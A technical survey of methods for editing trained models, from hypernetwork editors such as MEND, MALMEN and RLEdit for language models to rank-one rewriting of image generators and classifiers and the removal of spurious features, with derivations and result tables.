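Editable Training was slightly better than MEND on BART-base and clearly better on distilGPT-2, the hardest of the small-model tests. But MEND still worked on models tens of times larger, where neither of the earlier learned editors was usable.

MEND's lead over plain fine-tuning varied by model. On GPT-J, MEND made somewhat more of the edits and did a quarter as much damage. On the 11-billion-weight T5, fine-tuning did almost as well as MEND.

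These models date from 2018 to 2021, and the tests were easy by later standards. For the GPT models, the "rephrased" input was the same passage with up to half its text cut from the beginning. On a harder set of questions for BART-base, MEND's edit success fell to 0.66.

### Why summed edits interfere

MEND handles a batch of corrections by computing an update for each one and summing the updates. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base, training a separate editor for each batch size.

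| Edits at once | MEND: edit success | MEND: drawdown | Editable Training: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

MEND degrades much more slowly than Editable Training, but at 125 edits it still loses about a third of them.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows the cause. Suppose one edit must raise the output by 1 for the input $u_1 = (1, 0)$, and another must lower it by 1 for $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the weights achieves the first edit, and subtracting $(0.6, 0.8)$ achieves the second. Doing both adds $(0.4, -0.8)$, which raises the output for $u_1$ by only 0.4 and lowers it for $u_2$ by only 0.4. The inputs overlap, so each update undoes part of the other. If both edits had to raise the output by 1, the combined update would overshoot,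 raising it by 1.6 for each input.

The editor cannot prevent this in a particular batch, because it transforms each gradient without any information about the other edits. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, point out that summing the editor's outputs looks like ordinary training on a batch but lacks the same justification. In ordinary training, each example's gradient estimates the same average gradient. The editor's outputs are separate weight changes, each meant for a different input, so their sum need not work for all of them.

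### MALMEN: merging updates by least squares

Tan and colleagues' method, MALMEN, keeps MEND's editor and replaces the sum. Let $S_j$ be the update the editor proposes for the $j$-th stored token. On its own, that update would change the layer's output for its own input by $d_j = S_ju_j$. MALMEN looks for one update $S$ that comes as close as possible to making all of these changes together:

$$\min_S\; \sum_j \|S u_j - d_j\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2$$

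With the inputs as the columns of $U$ and the wanted changes as the columns of $D$, the solution is

$$S^* = D\,U^\top\big(UU^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

In the two-input example with $\lambda = 0$, this gives $(1, -2)$, which makes both changes exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it gives $(0.8, -1.6)$, which makes 80% of each change with a smaller move in the weights. MALMEN learns $\lambda$ for each layer.

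The penalty is also numerically necessary. When there are fewer stored tokens than the layer has inputs, many updates fit equally well, and $UU^\top$ has no inverse. At 512 edits without the penalty, training stopped with an error on BERT-base, and every score on GPT-2 was zero.

Tan and colleagues then ran the same 512 edits with the least-squares step and with plain summing. The figures are percentages.

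| | BERT-base: edits | BERT-base: paraphrases | BERT-base: unrelated | GPT-2: edits | GPT-2: paraphrases | GPT-2: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed updates | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| Least squares | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 |

The "unrelated" columns give accuracy against the true answers. The low figures for GPT-2 don't by themselves show damage from editing, because a model that small answers few of the questions correctly even before it is edited.

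When MALMEN made 8,192 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, they succeeded 99.7% of the time on the edit examples and 92.8% on paraphrases. Tan and colleagues tested up to 16,384 edits and found that MALMEN could handle over a hundred times as many as MEND with similar performance, even after they retuned MEND for batches. Training the editor and making all 16,384 edits took 12.25 hours on one GPU, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT, a direct-rewriting method.

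Training on batches of this size would normally exhaust the memory, because backpropagation has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token of every edit. MALMEN avoids this by splitting the calculation in two. It first runs the edited language model on the test questions in small groups and accumulates the gradient for each edited weight matrix, which takes the same amount of memory however many edits there are. It then recomputes the editor's outputs group by group and uses a formula to pass the gradient on to them. This gives the same result as the usual procedure.

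MALMEN's edits do not extend to reversed questions. After learning the answer to "What is the capital of France?", the model can still fail on "Of what country is Paris the capital?" *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that MALMEN's way of combining gradients adds noise, and instead trains the editor directly on the output changes the final update must produce.

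### RLEdit: training on a model that keeps changing

An operator who corrects errors as users report them has to apply edits one after another instead of in one batch of thousands, so each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. This is a further problem for MEND and MALMEN, whose training uses only the original weights. Once an edit changes those weights, the same question produces different inputs and error signals in the later layers, and the averages used for normalisation no longer fit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the practical limit for such editors at around 100 edits.

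Li and colleagues tried what seems the natural remedy, retraining the editor before every edit. They made 8,000 edits in 400 batches of 20, using short factual questions from the zsRE dataset, and tested all the edits at the end. The table gives the percentage that still worked.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained each time | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
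| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained each time | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

Retraining the editor barely helped, so stale training can't be the whole explanation. A newly trained editor suits the current weights, but its loss doesn't account for earlier edits, so it can overwrite them.

RLEdit, Li and colleagues' own method, deals with both problems by practising on whole sequences:

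1. Starting from the original weights, take a practice edit, compute its gradient, transform it and apply the update.
2. Score the result.
3. Take the next edit from the *updated* weights, and continue to the end of the sequence.
4. Add up the scores and only then update the editor.

The score after edit $t$ is

$$r_t = -\Big(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\mu^{\,t-i}L_i + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big)$$

$L_t$ combines the loss on the new edit with a KL term on unrelated inputs. The sum applies the same two terms to the previous $k$ edits, giving older edits less weight, to discourage the editor from overwriting them. The last term keeps each update $\Delta_t$ small. The KL term compares the current outputs with those of the original model, rather than the model one edit earlier, so it penalizes all the drift accumulated across edits.

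Li and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning terms, with the update as the action, the current weights as part of the state and $r_t$ as the reward. Because the losses are differentiable, the method trains the editor by backpropagating the total directly into it rather than by trial and error.

After the 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model also answered 87.3% of paraphrased prompts correctly. Each edit took an average of 0.22 seconds, including training. In a separate run of 3,000 edits, the model's scores on six general language tests stayed close to the original. Adding the same training procedure to MEND and MALMEN improved them by an average of 23% and 52%, respectively, across Li and colleagues' measures.

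RLEdit's advantage over plain MALMEN varies by model. On a fact-checking dataset with Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN kept 94.6% of its 8,000 edits, almost as many as RLEdit's 95.4%. On Llama-3-8B, MALMEN kept 0.01% and RLEdit 95.3%. How quickly an editor goes stale evidently depends a great deal on the model, and the paper does not explain why.

### EMSEdit: more than one step per edit

MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit each compute the gradient for an edit once, at the starting weights, but the slope of the loss may be quite different after a large update. EMSEdit, by Xiaopeng Li and colleagues, splits the edit into steps, two by default. At each step it computes the gradient at the current weights, transforms it and applies the update. For sequences of edits, each step has its own editor network, and the later one is smaller because gradients tend to shrink after the first step. For one large batch, a single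 editor handles both steps and is trained after each step.

In EMSEdit, Xiaopeng Li and colleagues also replace the KL term used in training with a penalty on the squared size of the weight change. The KL term took 29% of the training time for batches and 43% for sequences.

The table gives their results on Llama-3-8B as percentages. CounterFact is a dataset of false statements that the editor must make the model accept. *UltraEdit* (2025), whose method needs no trained editor, provides the outside comparison.

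| Test | Method | Edits | Paraphrases | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, one batch of 16,384 | MALMEN | 69.3 | 66.6 | 45.5 |
| | EMSEdit | 84.2 | 80.9 | 49.4 |
| CounterFact, one batch of 8,192 | MALMEN | 51.1 | 29.6 | 78.4 |
| | EMSEdit | 98.0 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| zsRE, 600 batches of 30 | RLEdit | 90.2 | 88.8 | 42.0 |
| | UltraEdit | 87.4 | 84.3 | 49.9 |
| | EMSEdit | 95.4 | 93.9 | 42.2 |
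| CounterFact, 400 batches of 20 | RLEdit | 64.0 | 57.6 | 41.7 |
| | UltraEdit | 63.6 | 48.4 | 43.9 |
| | EMSEdit | 94.2 | 79.5 | 40.6 |

EMSEdit made the most edits successfully in every test, but it preserved unrelated facts less well, as the last column shows. The gap was largest for the CounterFact batch, where its score on unrelated facts was 21 points below MALMEN's. GPT-J and Gemma-2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 14 and 12 points. Some loss of locality is unsurprising, because a parameter-space penalty also made De Cao and colleagues' editor overturn unrelated verdicts. Xiaopeng Li and colleagues rank the methods by the plain average of the three scores, which hides the loss. An operator who cares most about preserving unrelated facts might well prefer MALMEN for such a batch.

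Extra steps also increase the overfitting. In a run of 400 batches on Llama-3-8B, two steps raised the share of successful edits from 89.3% to 95.6%, but four steps lowered it to 55.2% and the score on unrelated questions to 16.4%. A single batch of 8,192 edits has no later edits to disturb, and four steps did best there, with 94.6% of edits successful against 70.2% for one step.

EMSEdit's clearest practical gain is that it needs fewer practice edits. RLEdit usually trains on as many practice edits as it will later make. In a test with small batches, EMSEdit trained on a sequence of 100 batches did better than RLEdit at any length up to 600. For single batches, EMSEdit needed only one training step to beat MALMEN trained on all the available data.

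### Learning which weights to change

All these editors compute the size and direction of an update, but the researcher chooses which layers to update. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a hypernetwork to select which weights to change in a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes text as tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on the misclassified picture then changes those weights.

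They first narrowed the search by fine-tuning different groups of layers on 100 pictures of volleyball that the classifier had mistaken for basketball. The feed-forward layers in blocks 8 to 10 of 12 gave the best balance of generality and locality. Within those layers, the hypernetwork outputs a mask of ones and zeros, and each entry switches a whole row or column of weights on or off.

Real misclassified pictures are too scarce to train on, so the method makes its own practice edits:

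1. Paste a patch of one picture onto another, which usually shifts the classifier's predictions.
2. Compute a mask from the patched picture.
3. Take five gradient steps on the selected weights, aiming to restore the predictions for the clean picture.
4. Update the hypernetwork to reduce the remaining KL divergence plus a penalty on the size of the mask.

A strict choice between zero and one has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a steep but smooth curve. The loss has no term for unrelated pictures, so locality comes only from limiting how many weights can change. This makes the method a parameter-space constraint in which the choice of weights is learned. At editing time, the user sets a threshold that trades generality for locality, allowing from 12.4% down to 0.83% of the classifier's weights to change.

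The benchmark is more demanding than most. It contains 2,354 photographs in 16 groups of similar errors, such as ambulances misclassified as minibuses, and 1,952 generated pictures in unusual styles. Each edit uses one picture, and the generality test uses the rest of its group. For locality, Yang and colleagues picked 2,071 pictures that the classifier gets right by a narrow margin, with the top two probabilities less than 0.05 apart, so almost any disturbance will flip some of them.

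Nearly every method could correct the single picture. The learned masks gave the best combinations of generality and locality overall, while MEND and KnowledgeEditor had low locality on the photographs and transferred poorly to the generated pictures. Both had been trained on changes to arbitrary labels, which may have prepared them poorly for errors of this kind.

Sparsity by itself accounts for part of the success. Random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with an $L_1$ penalty, and fell far behind the learned masks only when less than 1.65% of the weights could change. The learned masks seem to depend on the type of error, since they overlapped much more for pictures in the same group than for those in different groups. The experiments cover only one edit at a time.

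### Learned editors in 2026

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned choice of which layers to edit with RLEdit's training on sequences of edits. One hypernetwork uses the gradients from all the candidate layers to select some of those layers, and another produces their updates. The reward for training the selection is the difference in score between updating only the selected layers and updating every layer. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by an average of 8.48% while changing half as many layers per edit.

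Wang and colleagues also report that existing methods begin to lose general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000 of 20,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues had described RLEdit as stable beyond 10,000 edits. HiEdit's KL term, as written, compares each model with the one just before it, so small changes in the outputs could accumulate with little penalty.

MEND's design is still in use. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND's editor to models that take both images and text. Many newer models have a third matrix in each feed-forward layer that acts as a gate, which this method does not edit. RLEdit has become a standard baseline, for example in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026).

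*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) replaces the trained editor with a general-purpose language model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were given tools to inspect an image classifier's activations and rewrite its weights, but no access to gradients. Each request came with five or eight example images to correct and 64 whose predictions should stay the same. In a preliminary study, over 90% of Opus's changes were to the final layer, and most of them amounted to a rank-one update. Opus found the features that set the example images apart, then raised their weights for the wanted class and lowered them for the old one.

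Ropinski and Kranz expressed this habit as a formula and simulated it during training to prepare the classifier for editing, much as Editable Training simulates gradient steps. On a task of fixing confusions between classes, this preparation raised the net score, which sets successful corrections against side effects. Astra scored 0.79 on prepared classifiers, compared with 0.46 on ordinary ones, and Opus scored 0.74, compared with 0.44. In four of the nine settings, ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit, and preparing them added little on average.

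## Making an image model treat one concept as another

Opus arrived at its rank-one updates by inspecting example images. Six years earlier, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) had derived a formula for such updates in networks that generate pictures, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) then adapted the formula to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Both methods rewrite a single layer so that it treats one concept as another, without practice edits or a hypernetwork.

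### A layer as a memory

An image network represents a picture as a grid, with a vector of features at each position. Bau and colleagues call the vector that enters a layer at one position a *key*, $k$, and the vector the layer returns for it a *value*, $v$. In their example, the key has 512 entries. The value is a 3 × 3 patch of output positions with 256 features at each, or 2,304 numbers. The layer's weights form a 2,304 × 512 matrix $W$, and $v = Wk$. Positions that show similar things in different pictures have similar keys, so one key can stand for a concept such as "dome".

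If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ would store every pair perfectly. Multiplying it by $k_j$ would return exactly $v_j$, because every other term would be zero. But a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such keys. A layer has to handle many more, so the keys overlap and the matrix can only approximate the values. Bau and colleagues treat the trained weights as the least-squares approximation, which is the $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$.

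Suppose a user wants the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. The new matrix $W' = W + \Delta$ must satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly, and should otherwise keep the squared error as low as possible. At a least-squares optimum the remaining errors have no correlation with the keys, so the new error is the old error plus the disturbance that $\Delta$ causes:

$$\sum_i \|v_i - W'k_i\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2$$

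Only the last term depends on $\Delta$. Let $C = \sum_i k_ik_i^\top$ be the second-moment matrix of the keys, which records how strongly the keys vary in each direction. The problem becomes

$$\min_\Delta\; \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^\top\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$$

Each row of $\Delta$ is a separate problem. For a row $\delta$ that must satisfy $\delta^\top k_* = \rho$, setting the derivative of $\delta^\top C\delta - 2\mu(\delta^\top k_* - \rho)$ to zero gives $C\delta = \mu k_*$, so $\delta = \mu\, C^{-1}k_*$. The constraint then fixes $\mu = \rho / (k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. Stacking the rows gives

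$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The update is an outer product, so it has rank one. Its direction $C^{-1}k_*$ depends only on the edited key and $C$, which the user can compute once per layer from sample pictures. The new value affects only how far each row moves along that direction.

The formula is useful even if the trained weights are not a least-squares optimum, because it still minimises the average change in the layer's outputs on the sample. It is therefore a function-space constraint on one layer. The change $(0.01, 0.99)$ in the earlier two-weight model is what the formula gives when $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. ROME applies the same idea to language models, and MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends it to editing many facts at once.

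### How much of an edit leaks to a neighbour

For any other key $k$, the update changes the layer's output by a fraction of the intended change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose the edited key, for a snowy road, is $(1, 0)$, and the key of a neighbouring concept, such as a ski slope, is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A plain update ignores the other keys, which amounts to setting $C$ to the identity matrix. The fraction is then the overlap of the two keys, 0.60, so the layer's output for the ski slope moves by 60% of the change meant for the road.

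Now suppose the sample contains the ski slope, along with a faint scatter of other keys in every direction:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\,I = \begin{pmatrix}0.46 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.74\end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $C^{-1}k_*$ is proportional to $(0.74, -0.48)$. It becomes $(1, -0.65)$ when scaled so that the edited key still receives the full change. The leakage to the ski slope is now $0.6 - 0.65 \times 0.8$, or about 0.08.

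This protection increases the change to some other keys. A key at right angles to the ski slope, $(0.8, -0.6)$, would receive 119% of the intended change, compared with 80% under the plain update. This happens because such keys are rare in the sample and the edit, as with a KL penalty, protects only what the sample contains.

*Memory by Design* (2026) found a similar effect in sequence models, which write associations into a memory as they process their input. In a test that repeatedly wrote to a key near a stored one, the version that tracked the full covariance settled at the lowest error, followed by one that tracked only its diagonal.

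### Rewriting an image generator

A real layer does more than multiply by a matrix. It also adds offsets, rescales its outputs and applies ReLUs, so no formula gives the exact update. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$ and search for the other vector, $\Lambda$, by gradient descent:

$$\min_\Lambda\; \big\|v_* - f(k_*;\, W + \Lambda d^\top)\big\|$$

Here $f$ is the whole layer, including its non-linear parts. A variant that updates the full matrix and projects it back onto the permitted form every ten steps disturbed the rest of the picture less.

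The user specifies the edit by copying and pasting. For example, they might copy a rider's helmet from one generated picture and paste it onto a horse's head in another. The copied region provides the values, and the region where it is pasted provides the keys. The user then marks a few more horses' heads, which determine the direction $d$. After about eight seconds of computation, the generator puts hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although its training pictures contained no horses with hats.

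Bau and colleagues measured two edits to a StyleGAN2 image generator trained on pictures of churches. The table gives the share of dome pixels that changed to the intended object and the average visual change outside the domes, measured by LPIPS, a standard perceptual scale on which lower is better.

| Method | Domes to spires: changed | Domes to spires: change elsewhere | Domes to trees: changed | Domes to trees: change elsewhere |
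|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted direction | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Restricting the direction reduced the damage by more than 90% and made the edit generalize better. A third edit, which added smiles to faces, worked less well. It raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 84.4%. Changing the same layer without a restriction raised the share to 90.9%, but changed the rest of the picture about seven times as much.

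The same technique can remove things from images. Of 1,000 church pictures from the original model, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom, because the training pictures included stock photographs. A rank-one edit removed all of them. Switching off the 60 features most associated with the text still left four pictures with text at the bottom and distorted other parts of the images. Some concepts need more than one direction. An edit to remove glasses from faces had rank three, and it still left the side pieces of some frames and the distortion caused by the lenses.

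### From generators to classifiers

A classifier returns a label, so there is no output picture from which to copy the wanted object. Santurkar and colleagues get the keys and values from an *exemplar* instead, which is a pair of pictures: an original $x$ and an altered copy $x'$. To make a classifier treat a snowy road as an ordinary one, the procedure is:

1. Choose a picture $x$ that contains a road, and mark the road with a mask.
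2. Make $x'$ by pasting snow texture over the marked area.
3. Run $x'$ through the network as far as the chosen layer. The vectors that enter the layer at the masked positions are the keys.
4. Run $x$ through that layer as well. The vectors that leave it at the same positions are the values.
5. Find the main direction $d$ of the exemplar's keys, and compute $C$ from the keys of a large set of ordinary pictures.
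6. Optimise the update so that the new keys produce the old values:

$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\|v_{ij} - f(k_{ij};\, W')\big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

The sum runs over the set $S$ of masked positions. The keys come from the altered picture because the network's inputs will contain snow, and the values come from the original because the later layers already handle roads correctly.

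None of these steps uses a class label. If $x$ shows a police van, fine-tuning on $x'$ with the label "police van" may teach the network to associate snow with police vans. The edit contains no information about police vans as a class, so a layer that treats snow as road should help just as much with fire trucks.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the mask was unnecessary, because matching the two pictures at every position worked better than matching them only where the concept appears. They suggest that the unaltered regions help preserve the layer's existing behaviour.

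### Vehicles on snow and the "iPod" label

The snow test used VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The only exemplar was a picture of a police van with snow pasted over the road. The test images were real photographs from seven other classes, including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. Each class had about 20 photographs, except traffic lights, which had nine. The edit reduced errors consistently across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar brought no improvement, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones.

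Treating snow as road could reduce accuracy where snow is a useful clue, as it is for the class "ski". Of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, 246 contain snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three pictures. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy to pass. VGG16 classifies only 73.7% of all the test pictures correctly, so the snow pictures were unusually easy, and the edit is probably less likely to cause errors on easy pictures.

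The other practical test concerned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can classify a picture by choosing the best-fitting class name. Earlier researchers had found that paper with "iPod" written on it makes CLIP classify household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the error with six objects, including a mug, a vase and a wine bottle. Blank paper did not cause the error.

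They then edited CLIP so that the text "iPod" produced the same values as a blank area. One exemplar was enough, either a photograph of a teapot with the handwritten label or a stock picture of a can opener with the word typed on it. Both versions corrected every error without substantially reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning the last part of the network corrected most of the errors, but it also made the model associate "iPod" with teapots, the class in the exemplar, and recognise real iPods less often. The evidence covers only one word on six objects.

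### The large synthetic test

To test many more edits, Santurkar and colleagues generated exemplars automatically. A segmentation model finds a concept, such as wheels, in existing pictures, and a style-transfer model gives it a new texture, such as wood. The researchers used eight textures and kept only concepts that mattered to at least three classes. They tested VGG and ResNet classifiers, some trained on ImageNet and some on Places, a dataset of scenes.

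Each edit used examples from a single class, for instance three cars with wooden wheels. The test covered other pictures of that class and pictures from other classes, such as scooters with wooden wheels. It counted only pictures that the classifier had got right before the alteration. If wooden wheels cause 100 errors, an edit that leaves 75 scores 25%, and one that raises the total to 110 scores −10%.

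Editing with three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points in classes not used for the edit. It also reduced errors on wood textures that were not in the exemplars. Fine-tuning also corrected errors in the class it was trained on, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed.

These results exclude every setting that lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by more than 0.25%, which is a net increase of 125 errors on ImageNet's test set. If no setting for a concept stayed within that limit, Santurkar and colleagues made no edit. The exclusion could have favoured one method, so they also plotted errors corrected against accuracy lost for the full range of settings. The exact limit made little difference. When fine-tuning could use more exemplars or lose more accuracy, its results on other classes often got worse.

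Optimizing the same objective without the rank-one restriction corrected far fewer errors, both in the exemplars' class and in other classes. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the restriction prevents the layer from overfitting to a few pictures. On VGG16, editing later layers worked better than editing earlier ones.

But the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The fine-tuning baselines had no KL penalty or limit on weight movement, so they were weaker than the constrained versions described earlier. And although an edit needs only a few exemplars, choosing the layer, learning rate and number of steps required many more altered pictures, including some from other classes. For the snow and iPod tests, Santurkar and colleagues reused settings that had worked well in the synthetic test. A user with one exemplar would have to do the same or collect a validation set.

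### Someone has to name the concept

Before the method can be used, someone has to do the hardest part of the diagnosis, which is to discover that snow is the problem, find or make a picture that isolates it, and decide what the network should treat it as. A misclassified photograph doesn't provide this information, since the error may be due to the lighting, the camera angle or something else in the background.

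The automated alterations can help diagnose which concepts a network relies on. When Santurkar and colleagues changed the texture of grass, VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. Networks differ in the concepts they rely on. Changing the trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but VGG16's by less than 5%. This search can find only concepts that the segmentation model recognises.

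*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that requires less work from the user. The method generates pairs of pictures, and the user only has to accept or reject each altered picture as new training data. But most of the paper's experiments used another network in place of the user.

Even a correct diagnosis may not justify the edit, because the network may need a concept that misleads it about one class to recognise another. Santurkar and colleagues warn against the snow edit if some classes can't be recognised without snow. They also excluded such cases from the synthetic test by hand. For example, they did not alter dogs in pictures of poodles, because a network can hardly distinguish breeds once every dog has the same artificial texture. The reported success rates therefore apply to concepts that a person had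 already judged safe to edit.

### Editing weights that already have names

A *concept bottleneck model* makes the diagnosis easier by naming the concepts in advance. Each unit in its second-to-last layer corresponds to a named concept, such as "a green color", and the last layer adds up these concepts to score each class. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) converted an ImageNet classifier to this form. They took the concepts from the language model GPT-3 and used CLIP to match units to them, so nobody had to label pictures with concepts.

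A user can correct some errors by hand. If the model mistakes a grasshopper for a cricket, the user looks for a concept that is strongly active in the picture and matters for grasshoppers but not for crickets. Oikarinen and colleagues chose "a green color". They raised its weight for "grasshopper" by $\Delta w$ and lowered its weight for "cricket" by the same amount. If the concept's activation is $a$, this changes the difference between the two scores by $2a\,\Delta w$. If the activation is 2 and the wrong class leads by 0.6, $\Delta w$ has to be just over 0.15.

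Five such edits changed ten of the last layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation set and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy on the 500 validation pictures in the ten affected classes rose by 4.2 percentage points.

The true gain is probably smaller than reported, because Oikarinen and colleagues reported five edits that proved beneficial on validation pictures, and those same pictures helped to choose the edits. The overall gain of 0.04 points is also smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.05. The conversion itself had already lowered accuracy considerably from the original classifier's 76.13%.

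Hand-editing also works only when the concepts are right but the last layer weighs them wrongly. If the model detects a hat that isn't there, or has no concept for the pattern that distinguishes two snakes, the fault lies in an earlier layer. The snow edit changes an earlier layer, where the network represents the concept, so it can affect every class that uses that concept, while each hand edit changes how much one concept counts for two classes.

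### Removing spurious features

Much of the later work aims to stop a classifier from relying on a *spurious feature*, something that accompanied a class in the training pictures but does not define it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the rank-one update for this, taking the keys from a picture that contains the feature and the values from a copy with the feature removed.

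They object to Santurkar and colleagues' setting because a new concept's key may lie partly outside the space that the stored keys span, so $C$ holds no information about that part. In the linear derivation above, this should be harmless. If part of the new key is orthogonal to every stored key, an update along that part alone makes the correction without disturbing anything stored. Their stronger objection is that a few pictures of an unfamiliar concept give only a rough estimate of its key. Correcting a spurious feature avoids this difficulty because the feature was common in training and the network already responds correctly to the cleaned picture.

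Yang and colleagues also vary which layer they edit. They estimate how much an edit to each layer could reduce the difference between the two predictions, edit the most promising layer, and repeat until the difference is small or accuracy has fallen too far. A practical test used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The table gives accuracy on pictures with and without patches.

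| Method | Cleaned pictures used | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Rank-one, last layer | 10 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Rank-one, chosen layers | 10 | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

A successful edit lowers accuracy on the pictures with patches, because the patch had been revealing the correct answer. Plain drawdown on those pictures would count this drop as damage.

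The method can also disable a planted trigger, a small pattern that an attacker has added to training pictures to force a particular wrong label. On ImageNet, editing with one cleaned picture reduced the trigger's success rate from 87.2% to 1.6%, but overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points, far more than Santurkar and colleagues allowed. With 20 cleaned pictures, the success rate fell to 0.1% and accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points. With a single picture, choosing the layer was not clearly better than editing just the last one, which left a success rate of 3.0% but preserved about one point more of the overall accuracy.

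The best depth at which to intervene may depend on the image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that information from a visual cue spreads beyond the cue's original position as it passes through a classifier, and that local corrections stop working in later layers. Choosing the depth for each input worked better than using any fixed depth. This spreading might also help explain why Santurkar and colleagues, who edited late layers, got better results without a mask.

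Paired examples can also guide edits to language models. *SWEET* (2026) adds irrelevant information to reasoning problems and selects those that a model answers correctly without the addition but incorrectly with it. It uses these pairs of original and altered problems to find the components responsible for the errors, then edits their weights to suppress the effect of the added information.

### Edits to the last layer, and features that classes share

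Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one weight per class. They train a copy of the last layer to recognise the spurious feature as if it were a class, and use the copy to find the connection that matters most for it. In the original classifier, they then replace that connection's weight $w_j$ with

$$w_j' = -\,\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

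where $w$ contains all the weights for the class. This puts the class's new decision boundary at right angles to the old one. If the weights are $(2, 1)$ and the first is the one to change, it goes from 2 to −1. Since the full change is often too drastic, the user can move only part of the way.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The edit raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 75.3% to 93.2%. On CelebA, where a classifier of hair colour does badly on blond men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 48.8% to 84.9%. Hakemi and colleagues' method does not need the original training data, but someone must still name the feature and supply examples of it. The rule for setting the size of the change also uses the accuracy of each group, so the user needs some pictures with group labels.

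The method works less well when classes share features. In a network that separates odd digits from even ones, the method could suppress every digit except 3. Hakemi and colleagues suggest that this is because every feature that identifies a 3 also appears in an 8.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, found a similar problem without naming the features first. SALVE trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activity into a small number of active features, and then strengthens or weakens the last-layer weights associated with one feature. In a ten-class picture classifier, one feature responded to towers. Suppressing it barely affected accuracy on churches, which the network could also recognise by other features, but lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. A user who associated towers only with churches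 would not have predicted the effects on petrol pumps and chain saws.

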